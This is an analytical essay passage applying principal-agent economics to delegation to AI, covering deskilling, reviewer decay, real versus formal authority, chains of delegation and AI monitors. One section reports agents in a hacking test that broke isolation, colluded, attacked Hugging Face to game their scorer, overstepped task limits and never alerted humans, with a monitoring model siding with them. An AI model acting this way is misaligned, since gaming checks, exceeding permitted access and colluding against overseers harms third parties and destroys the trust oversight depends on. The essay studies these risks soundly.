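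The doctors were also still using the tool on other days. They may have kept their skill but paid less attention because they had got used to a machine pointing things out. In agency theory that would be a problem of effort, which an employer could deal with through monitoring or incentives. The study's results don't show whether the doctors lost skill or paid less attention.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, with no statistically significant differences. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%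 before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after, but almost all of the apparent gain between the first and last periods disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctors had done the examinations.

Pedersen and colleagues found neither lasting harm nor lasting learning. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, and averaging over many examinations could have hidden a brief dip. Still, theirs is the more direct test of whether skill survives once AI is gone. The two studies share an author, Yuichi Mori, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain why their results differ.

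*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

In the strongest experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a GPT-4 tutor with high-school mathematics students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial randomly assigned nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish school to ordinary study, a tutor that worked much like ChatGPT, or a tutor with safeguards. The students had four 90-minute sessions.

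An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the safeguarded one than without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, but the safeguards largely prevented this.

Random assignment makes it much easier to conclude that the AI caused the harm here than in the Polish study. But these students were learning new material, so most of them had no skill to lose. The experiment supports the learning term in the equations, in which people learn less when they do less of the work themselves, but provides no evidence about the forgetting term.

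Pilots had the skill to begin with. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different levels of automation. Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They did worse at thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

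This is bad news for anyone who supervises AI, since supervision consists mostly of thinking tasks. Inside Science also reports the study's conclusion that pilots may keep these skills if they stay engaged while the automation flies. But the sample was small, and varying the automation in a simulator doesn't show how good the same pilots were years earlier.

Park and colleagues use results like these to estimate how fast people forget. They estimate a separate rate for each field from a single number. Any forgetting curve could match one number, and they acknowledge that such a fit can't test the model. They use the Polish result for medicine, which the Norwegian trial didn't reproduce, and the 17% gap for education, which they treat as lost skill.

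They also fitted their equation to mathematics scores and internet use in 15 countries. The fit is close, but they say it doesn't establish causation. Nobody has yet observed the threshold or the two separate outcomes that the models predict. The studies of doctors, students and pilots measured how well people do a job themselves. Judging somebody else's work may be easier, and that ability may last longer.

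### Good results from a failing reviewer

An organisation could lose its competent reviewers without any change in the quality of its output. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a simple formula for a system in which a reviewer corrects an agent's mistakes. If the agent gets a share r of its tasks right and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, the share that comes out right is

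r + (1 − r) × c.

With r at 0.667 and c at 0.7, the result is 0.90. Anyone who judged the agent by the corrected work would think it 35% more reliable than it is. Azevedo calls this masking and recommends basing an agent's authority on its success rate before correction.

The reviewer's decline can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the agent improves until it gets 85% of tasks right. With fewer errors to correct, the reviewer gradually gets worse at catching them, until she catches only a third. The output is still 90% correct, so nobody sees a reason to worry. Then the work changes, and the agent's success rate drops back to 66.7%. The output falls to 78% correct, whereas the reviewer would have kept it at 90% with her earlier skill.

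More checking may not make up for less skill. In another of Azevedo's examples, the agent is right 55% of the time and the target is 80% accuracy. A reviewer who catches 65% of errors has to check 85% of the output to reach the target. A reviewer who catches half would miss it even after checking everything, with 77.5% of the output correct. Azevedo assumes that reviewers never spoil correct work, so real results could be worse. Azevedo tested the wider theory on simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, not on a working organisation.

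A principal can detect a reviewer's loss of competence by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. Huang and Vishnoi suggest a similar test for workers, who would do randomly chosen tasks without AI. Both tests require someone who knows the right answers.

### AI reviewers

If people can no longer judge the work, perhaps other AI systems can. Anthropic has already used Claude to go through millions of flagged transcripts. An AI reviewer doesn't forget through lack of practice, and it can cheaply give a second opinion on every job.

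For some work this is a complete answer. A buyer who can't program can still see whether a program passes a test. Someone has to write a test that captures what the buyer wants, but only once.

Elsewhere, the principal has to measure how good the AI reviewer is, but this takes few experts. To estimate a catch rate of around 70% to within five percentage points, she needs about 320 planted errors. A specialist who can prepare 20 a day would finish in 16 days, and the result would apply to every copy of that reviewer. A society could then manage with a small group of competent people in each field instead of a competent person in every office. This is a strong reply to the fear that widespread deskilling must leave AI unsupervised.

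However, specialists can plant only the kinds of error they know about. Once an AI system is better than they are, they may not be able to tell whether a disagreement with it comes from its mistake or theirs. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the agent or its work changed substantially. The group also needs recruits, who would normally learn by doing the routine work that everyone else has handed to AI.

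The reviewer and the agent may share blind spots too, particularly if developers trained them on similar data. Suppose an agent gets one task in ten wrong. A reviewer that catches 70% of these errors, whatever their kind, leaves 3% of the output wrong. If the reviewer can never see half of the errors and catches 70% of the rest, 6.5% of the output stays wrong. A test made of planted errors that both systems handle well would miss the difference. In Anthropic's incidents, one of the monitors accepted a model's mistaken reasoning that its environment was simulated. (Reviewers that collude with the systems they check are a separate problem.)

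AI reviewers therefore reduce the number of competent people that oversight needs, perhaps by a lot. Those who remain matter more, and a principal who can't judge the work can't assess their competence either, so she still depends on licensing, peer review or their reputation.

### Whether decay changes the theory

An economist can add the principal's skill to an agency model as a stock that shrinks with delegation and grows with practice. The principal would then weigh the lost skill against the benefits of delegating. If she foresees the loss, the earlier conclusion still holds, and she delegates only when she expects to gain over the whole period.

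Huang and Vishnoi's worker ends up worse off because she considers only current results. They also study a version in which she applies a penalty to delegating, which could represent the future value of her skill. A penalty of 0.11 per task has the same effect on her choices as lowering the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.4. For a worker with a skill of 0.4, the dividing line then rises from 24% delegated to 43%, so the worker who started at 30% recovers.

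Aviation regulators try to achieve a similar result through rules. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration has told airlines that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills. In Park and colleagues' simulation, working without AI one day in five nearly doubled average skill, from 0.16 to 0.31, when the AI's capability was 0.90, but people would still have lost most of their skill.

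When principals don't plan ahead, the decay of their skills makes the usual measure of success misleading. In the original example, the investor on her own would have fallen $4,000 short of the best decisions, and delegation cost her $1,000, so she gained $3,000. Suppose that after ten years without practice she would fall $9,000 short. Delegation now seems to gain her $8,000, although her account is doing no better than before. Her supplier could also provide much worse service, or charge much more, before she would be better off taking the work back.

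The Polish figures show the same pattern. Before the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of examinations without AI and 25.3% with it. If the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was real and AI caused it, the tool made up only part of a loss it had caused, and clinics that compared only the later results would have counted this as an improvement.

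Agency theory therefore has to account for change over time when the principal's competence decays, but its conclusions still hold as long as she knows how her competence is changing. That condition is hard to meet, since she may need the skill she is losing to notice the loss. The usual remedies for knowledge asymmetry also depend on a supply of experts that no single principal controls. A hospital that stops training its doctors to work without AI saves money now, but the loss of expertise also affects other hospitals that would have asked those doctors for a second opinion.

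## Formal authority and real authority

A principal can lose control even if she keeps the skill to judge every proposal her agent makes. If the agent is usually right, checking the proposals may not be worth her time. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

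In their model, real authority depends on who has the information. The boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she won't want to if he knows much more than she does and his aims are close enough to hers.

### The decision to check

Suppose the investor keeps the final say over her account, and her AI system proposes one investment a month. The model then works as follows:

1. Several investments are possible. At first neither side can tell them apart, and at least one would be a disaster.
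2. The system researches them and learns what each would bring with probability e.
3. At the same time, the investor does her own research and learns the same with probability E. A higher E costs her more effort.
4. If she is informed, she picks the investment that is best for her, whatever the system proposes.
5. If only the system is informed, she approves its proposal.
6. If neither is informed, nobody invests.

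She approves the proposal without understanding it because the alternatives are worse. Picking an investment blindly risks the disaster and refusing gains her nothing, while the system's choice benefits her on average.

Let B be the value to her of her best investment, and αB the average value to her of the one the system prefers. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent's choice serves her. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of research general, but if it is ½kE², her expected payoff is

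EB + (1 − E)eαB − ½kE².

Without her own research she would still get αeB on average, so becoming informed gains her only B(1 − αe). She adds research until the cost of a little more, kE, equals that gain:

E = (B/k)(1 − αe).

The table sets B and k to 1 and α to 0.9.

| Chance that the agent is informed (e) | Chance that the principal is informed (E) | Share of decisions the agent settles | Principal's payoff |
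|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 23% | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 73% | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 88% | 0.90 |

As the agent improves, the principal keeps her formal authority but does less of the research that would let her use it. She also does less when the agent is more loyal. With e at 0.99, raising the agent's loyalty, α, from 0.5 to 0.9 would reduce how often she is informed from about half the time to 11%.

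### Why ignorance can be efficient

The last column shows why an economist wouldn't call this a failure. The principal's payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.90 as the agent's chance of being informed rises from 0.50 to 0.99. If she still researched as much as before, she would get only 0.80, because she would spend effort correcting choices that were mostly good already.

Aghion and Tirole add a second benefit, initiative. An employee has less reason to work on a proposal if he expects his boss to overrule it. A boss who can become informed more easily gains control, but she may be worse off because her staff bring her fewer ideas. They find that a firm should always give a manager more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because her staff would believe a promise to leave them alone only if she were too busy to interfere.

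This qualifies Eisenhardt's proposition that agents serve principals better when the principals can verify what they do. Aghion and Tirole explain that models of monitoring assume both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, so more monitoring improves behaviour. In their own model, nobody knows at the start which project is best. Economists had therefore already found in the 1990s that a principal can be worse off with too much information.

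The initiative argument doesn't apply to an AI system that is indifferent to whether people accept its proposals. The investor could research every investment herself without reducing the system's initiative. She then has one less reason to stay uninformed, but the formula for E doesn't depend on that reason, and she still saves effort by not checking.

### When the agent's aims drift

Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed and known to the principal. Suppose an update to the AI system lowers α from 0.9 to 0.5 but leaves the system just as well informed. If the investor knows, she raises her own chance of being informed to about 0.5 and gets a payoff of 0.62. If she doesn't know, she carries on as before and gets 0.54, which is less than she got from the much less capable agent in the second row of the table. If α fell below about 0.45 without her noticing, she would be better off with no agent.

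Her own research may reveal the change, but slowly. In a special case of the model, α is the chance that both sides prefer the same investment. Over 100 decisions, she and the system are both informed about 11 times, and she expects to disagree with it in one of those cases. After the change, she would disagree in about five. That should make her suspicious, but at one investment a month, 100 decisions take more than eight years.

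*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting an AI system's authority through Bayesian learning, which means revising an estimate as new evidence arrives. This would suit an investor whose returns quickly showed whether a choice was good. When results are slow or ambiguous, the evidence has to come from independent checks, but a principal who follows the paper's formula makes few of them.

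She could check more often than the formula's optimum. Raising E from 0.11 to 0.20 would reduce her payoff by only 0.004, because a little extra effort near the optimum barely changes her payoff. It would also nearly double the number of disagreements she could learn from. The formula leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the principal already knows α.

### Choosing a weaker AI

So far the principal has done her own checking, but in most organisations an employee does it, and the employee's interest in getting the decision right may differ from the organisation's. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans analysed this case in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an organisation chooses whether a human or an AI makes the final decision, and the human has to make an effort to learn which option is best. If the organisation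 wants to encourage that effort, it is more likely to give the human authority. It may also spend less on making the AI reliable, or adopt a biased one.

A more reliable AI can make final decisions less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer always finds the right answer if she investigates and otherwise accepts the AI's. She cares enough about being right to investigate with a probability three times the AI's error rate. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she investigates 75% of cases, and about 94% of final decisions are right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she investigates only 45% of cases, and about 92% of final decisions are right. The reviewer prefers the more reliable AI because it saves her work, but an organisation that cares only about accuracy prefers the less reliable one.

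Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability, taken from a survey that had measured it. He randomly assigned each recruiter perfect predictions, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told them how accurate their AI was. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and judged applications more accurately than those with the 85% AI. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, but not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions.

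Recruiters with perfect predictions did best of all, so a weaker AI stops being the better choice once the alternative is accurate enough. In the invented example, an AI that was right 95% of the time would also beat the 75% one. About 96% of final decisions would be right, even though the reviewer would do little checking. There are also ways to keep her attentive without weakening the AI. Athey told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job. If the reviewer with the 85% AI cared twice as much about being right, she would investigate 90% of cases, and 98.5% of decisions would be right.

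### Who selects the options

An agent can also gain real authority by deciding what the principal sees. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the side without formal authority chooses which of its findings to pass on. An AI system that shortlists job applicants or summarises a file chooses what to pass on for every decision.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose whom to interview for 16 occupations. In each round, participants read five résumés and picked three, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. They chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some participants were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

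These participants could see the candidates the AI had passed over and were free to choose them. But Wilson and colleagues had matched the candidates' work histories for quality, so a participant who followed the AI gave up little in any single choice. The bias would be obvious only to somebody who looked at many choices. The result might be weaker with real vacancies, or with candidates who clearly differed in ability.

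Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. Park measured how readily AI models change a recommendation under business pressure. In one of 20 scenarios, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend either halting production or continuing and monitoring. Park then added to the scenario that the company was close to bankruptcy, faced fierce competition or owed a duty to its shareholders.

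Meta's Llama reversed its recommendation in 20 of 30 such tests before the usual final training and in 5 of 57 after it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reversed in 15 of 60 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. The training also changed how Llama ranked five groups with a stake in a decision. Shareholders came first 69% of the time before the training and 28% afterwards, while the share of rankings with customers first rose from 8% to 42%.

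Many people would want a model to insist on halting production at that factory. Park is concerned that the supplier decides where the model will be flexible, and the company that uses it can't renegotiate. But Park tested only models, and a manager who disagrees with a recommendation can ignore it. How much the supplier's choices matter depends on how often managers do their own research, which is E in Aghion and Tirole's formula.

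*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) similarly concludes that real authority moves to the people who configure the AI. Its reason is that an AI agent has no ambition of its own, which makes it a "perfect instrument" for whoever sets its goals, its permitted actions and the data it relies on.

### The drafting offices of imperial China

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, looks for precedents in the Chinese empire, where the emperor had final authority but couldn't read everything that officials sent him. The closest parallel to AI comes from the Ming dynasty. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 to take all executive power himself, which left nobody to process the paperwork. Grand secretaries came to do this work, reading incoming documents and attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each, which the emperor could approve or replace in vermilion ink.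 Approving a draft was easier than rejecting it, because rejection meant working through the problem again. According to a complaint in the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

After a great rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past the slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others, which gave them power over the emperor's decisions. Niu points out that they didn't have to falsify anything, since a report of famine couldn't influence the emperor's decision on a campaign if it arrived after he had approved it. AI systems that search an archive and pass on only the few documents they rank highest have a similar power.

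Niu's third case fits less well because it is more about fear than about the difficulty of becoming informed. Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor, brought a deer to court and called it a horse, then prosecuted the officials who contradicted him. The emperor could see the deer, but he lacked officials who dared to agree with him.

Even the Ming case is hard to interpret. An emperor who approves every draft may have lost control, or his secretaries may have learned to propose only what he wants. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. Ming emperors could also remove their secretaries, and the last emperor, Chongzhen, had about fifty in seventeen years. And Niu relies heavily on chronicles compiled by officials of later dynasties, who often had strong opinions about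 the people they described.

Niu also looks for the pattern in data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, on the theory that digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears about them. Niu compares a United Nations index of online government services with whether a public database recorded any AI incident in the country the following year. A rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident.

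That is thin evidence. It rests on 80 observations, and the main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A second method gave a clearer result but could use only six of the countries. The index measures online public services rather than the use of AI in government, and the database also covers incidents at private companies. Niu concedes that the data can't show whether a government prevents failures or hides them.

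The two scandals that Niu describes show more about how failures stay hidden. In the Netherlands, tax officials used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. Case officers had the formal authority to review each file, but they rarely overcame the presumption of guilt that came with a flag. In Australia, an automated scheme known as Robodebt sent welfare recipients demands for money and left them to prove that they didn't owe it. Both administrations were highly digitised, and in both countries the harm built up for years before official inquiries exposed it.

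One of Niu's proposed remedies would fit into Aghion and Tirole's model. It would require an AI system to list the documents it found but left out, with a reason for each. If this halved the investor's cost of research, she would be informed 22% of the time instead of 11%.

### The British crown

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has used the British monarchy to argue that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. English kings began collecting customs duties in the Middle Ages, had a large say in setting them and could spend the money. The modern tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks people could end up in a similar position, with AI-run institutions that act in their name but no longer answer to them.

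Critics reply that kings lost their power through force or the fear of it, not through gradual drift. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649. James II lost his throne in 1688, and Parliament offered it to successors who accepted limits on their power. The French executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later British monarchs gave up much of their remaining power without a fight, but they knew what had happened to kings who resisted. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is much closer to the sudden catastrophe that gradual disempowerment was supposed to replace.

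The critics are right about the turning points, but much power also shifted gradually between them. No monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament since Queen Anne in 1708, though no law took away the right to refuse. The right fell out of use because each monarch found it wiser not to exercise it, and after three centuries a refusal would cause a constitutional crisis.

The crown is also a poor match for Aghion and Tirole's model because the King isn't short of information. He receives government papers almost daily and regularly meets the prime minister. Learning more wouldn't restore his control, because Parliament controls the money and ministers would not carry out an order that defied Parliament. A Ming emperor who had stopped reading the drafts, by contrast, could regain control by reading them again, because his officials would still obey him.

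People who approve an AI system's proposals without reading them may be in the emperor's position or the King's. If they are like the emperor, they can recover control by doing more of their own research, provided they still have the skill. If they are like the King, other people and systems have come to depend on their approval, and a refusal would have no effect or would do too much harm to attempt. A company's board could find out which position it is in by occasionally refusing a proposal and checking whether anything changed.

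## Chains of delegation

When the board of a large organisation refuses a proposal, its refusal has to pass through several people to reach whoever does the work. Each of them is an agent of the person above and a principal to the person below, and together they form a chain of delegation.

Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000) describes parliamentary government as a chain of delegation. Voters delegate to legislators, legislators to a prime minister and other ministers, and ministers to officials. Accountability runs the other way, from officials to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters. Strøm thinks this arrangement may be particularly good at dealing with hidden information, because parties can screen politicians for years before they reach office. He is less confident that it deals with hidden action.

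The investor may be at the top of a similar chain. She instructs a company, and the company sets up a coordinating AI, which divides the job among sub-agents that read filings, compare funds and place orders. Unlike voters, who at least know that ministries exist, the investor may never learn how many sub-agents worked on her account or what the coordinating AI told them.

### How control shrinks along a chain

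In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that companies can't grow without limit because those at the top gradually lose control. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If each link in a chain carries out a share a of the intent above it, then n links carry out

aⁿ.

With a at 0.9, five links carry out 59% of the original intent. With a at 0.99, even 20 links carry out 82%.

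Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on stories and pictures one after another. In one series, 18 people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and a drawing of an owl ended up as a recognisable cat. Williamson expected information to be lost in this way even if everyone in the company had the same aims, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) point out in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. The loss affects reports going up the company as well as instructions coming down.

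The investor's instructions could also be distorted as they are passed down the chain. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) simulated a client who instructs a wealth manager, who then instructs an AI system. The system always followed its instructions exactly. When the instructions left out the client's liabilities, the system broke the client's requirements for ready cash in two of eight situations. When they misstated the balance between the client's interests and the manager's, four of its choices changed. Kurz and colleagues constructed these cases, so the results don't show how often such errors happen in practice.

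An owner can profit from a longer chain even though it weakens her control. Suppose every supervisor directs four subordinates, only those at the bottom produce anything, and a is 0.9. An hour of work is worth $1.50 to the owner if it serves her intent and nothing otherwise. If workers cost $1 an hour and supervisors are free, her profit is highest with three links and 64 workers, at about $6 an hour. A fourth link would lower the average value of an hour's work to $0.98, less than it costs. If AI workers cost $0.75 an hour, her most profitable choice is six links and 4,096 workers. Her profit rises to $193 an hour, while the share of work that serves her intent falls from 73% to 53%.

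In the example, a misdirected hour is wasted but harms no one. If each misdirected hour did ten cents' worth of damage to other people, the longer chain would cause $192 of damage an hour, almost as much as the owner's profit, and she would have no financial reason to shorten it.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. They argue from a simulation that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. They call an organisation uncontrollable when the people in charge know too little to diagnose what is wrong, and so can't correct it. But a random process with a point of no return will usually reach it if it runs for long enough. The claim therefore matters only if we know how long that takes, because many organisations close for other reasons first.

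### Chains that lose less

Williamson assumed that nothing repairs an error, but in a simple instruction a second error may correct the first. If the message is either "buy" or "sell" and each of five links reverses it 10% of the time, it arrives correctly 66% of the time, rather than the 59% implied by Williamson's assumption, because two reversals cancel out. A second error rarely corrects a complicated instruction, because there are many more ways to get it wrong.

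The principal can also bypass the chain. If the investor looks at the finished work herself and corrects 80% of what went wrong over five links, the share that serves her intent rises from 59% to 92%. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could stop errors from building up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than the original. They are right about a message that only passes from one person to the next, but the investor still has the original and can compare the result with it, provided she has the skill to judge the result.

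Improving every link helps most when the chain is long. In Williamson's formula, raising a, the share of control kept at each link, from 0.9 to 0.95 increases overall control from 81% to 90% with three levels, but from 35% to 60% with 11. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses simulations of organisations with three to 11 levels to compare three ways to reduce control loss, namely mentoring, closer ties between bosses and their subordinates, and a second line of authority.

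In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), Calvo and Wellisz showed that control loss need not limit a company's size if workers can't tell when their boss is watching, since they then have a reason to work all the time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that this result requires some bold assumptions. If workers can tell, and work only when watched, control loss grows with each level. For example, if a supervisor who is working can watch each subordinate 80% of the time, people one level down work 80% of the time, those below them 64%, and those on the fifth level only 33%. An AI system that can recognise a test is closer to a worker who knows when the boss is watching.

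The right contracts may even eliminate the loss. Nahum Melumad, Dilip Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein, in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (1995), considered a principal who hires one agent and lets him hire another. The middleman tends to subcontract too little, because the subcontractor's rent is a cost to him. But the principal can do as well as if she had hired both agents directly, provided that three conditions hold:

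- The middleman accepts his own contract before he deals with the subcontractor.
- He doesn't mind risk.
- The principal can observe how much work he passes on, or what he pays for it.

The principal still bears the usual costs of hidden information, but the extra link adds nothing to them. A company could easily meet the last condition with AI, because software can log every task that a coordinating AI hands out. However, the result assumes that agents respond to pay.

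### Supervisors who side with workers

In a longer chain, someone also has to monitor the monitors. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man lifted, so each is tempted to leave more of the work to the other. A specialist could monitor them, but he might be lazy too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep whatever is left after he has paid the others, so that he loses money if he is lazy.

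An AI monitor with no use for money has no financial reason to monitor well, so some person or company further up the chain has to stand to lose something if the monitoring fails.

A supervisor may also side with the agent. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) adds a supervisor between the principal and the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard the agent's job is, which he can hide but not forge.

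Suppose a job costs a contractor either $40 or $60, and a principal who doesn't know which pays him $60. If a supervisor proves that the cost is $40, she can pay $40 instead. The contractor would then lose a rent of $20, so he will offer the supervisor up to $20 to keep quiet. To get an honest report, the principal has to offer the supervisor at least as much as the bribe is worth to him. A bribe is often worth less to the supervisor than it costs the contractor, perhaps because it has to take the form of favours. If a $20 bribe is worth only $14 to the supervisor, a reward of $14 is enough, and the principal keeps $6 of the $20 she saves, instead of the full $20 she would keep if the supervisor were incorruptible.

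In Tirole's model, supervisors and workers can collude, but the principal can prevent this by offering the supervisor a reward larger than the worker's bribe. This works only if the supervisor would rather have the reward than help the worker.

### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. Of these, about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened, based on the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

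Many of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they rarely stopped.

Williamson's model explains little of this. Every agent received OpenAI's instructions directly and understood them, so the instructions didn't weaken from one level to the next. OpenAI lost control when the agents started to follow requests from one another. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* argues that ties between people on the same level can reduce control loss, but this depends on superiors keeping their influence over the people directly below them. In this case, the agents put one another's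 requests ahead of the instructions from above.

The agents also built their own chain of delegation. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments from this agent, directly or through others.

The new chain had familiar problems. One agent accidentally impersonated another. A second agent announced a high-stakes plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and then went ahead. Some agents eventually began signing their messages cryptographically. A signature could show which agent had written an order, but not whether anybody had authorised that agent to give orders.

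The agents cooperated without the kind of bribes that Tirole models. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, but most agents simply shared what they had discovered. The investigators noticed no free-riding, the problem that Alchian and Demsetz's monitor is meant to prevent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

Self-interest still explains part of this behaviour. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, which could have helped them with their own tasks, and only 21 showed an interest in helping their peers. Some agents that took risks believed they had already ruined their chances. One agent proposed a risky experiment that others then tried, but abandoned its own version because the danger to its score seemed too great.

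None of the agents alerted a human. The investigators found between three and six that considered doing so, and some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had asked for permission obeyed.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They then had to decide who would monitor the model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that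 they would have noticed. Their conclusion that the agents rarely tried to hide anything from humans therefore rests partly on reports from a model that took part in the attack.

### Proposals for chains of AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current AI systems, the zone covers more or less anything that their safety training and instructions don't forbid, so a small misunderstanding can pass through several agents unchallenged. The paper recommends that agents notice when a request is ambiguous and question it or ask a human to check.

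If each of five links gets 10% of its instructions wrong, 59% of jobs arrive intact. If the agents learn to ask about half of the instructions they would otherwise get wrong, that share rises to 77%. This takes up to 250 questions for every 1,000 jobs, even if the agents never ask needlessly. If every question goes to a person, answering them quickly becomes a full-time job. Other agents could answer some of the questions, but OpenAI's agents asked one another for permission too.

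*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* examines why a coordinating AI may know less than its sub-agents. Each agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a sub-agent may have read documents that the coordinating AI never sees. The coordinating AI also can't predict a sub-agent's behavior from its internal parameters, and it may receive a short explanation instead of the full reasoning. The paper recommends the standard remedies for hidden action and hidden information, which assume that the coordinating AI is on the principal's side. If it sides with the sub-agents instead, the problem is the one Tirole described.

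Describing the chain of delegation to an AI agent may not help much. Kurz and colleagues gave AI agents the same data, calculators and approval checks, but three different styles of instruction. The agents made all 32 of the specified decisions when given ordinary professional instructions, and did the same when the instructions spelled out who was acting for whom. The approval checks may have mattered more than the wording of the instructions.

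The law instead holds somebody responsible for each link in the chain. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading summary of American agency law, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only if it has authority to do so. The appointing agent is then responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. If the investor's broker hands her account to a junior colleague who mismanages it, the broker is still responsible to her.

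A coordinating AI can't take on that responsibility, because the law treats it as a tool. The natural candidate is the company that runs it, which, like Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, has money to lose and so has a reason to keep the chain under control. This helps the investor, who is the company's principal, but not outsiders such as Hugging Face, who would have to rely on other parts of the law.

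### When the links are copies

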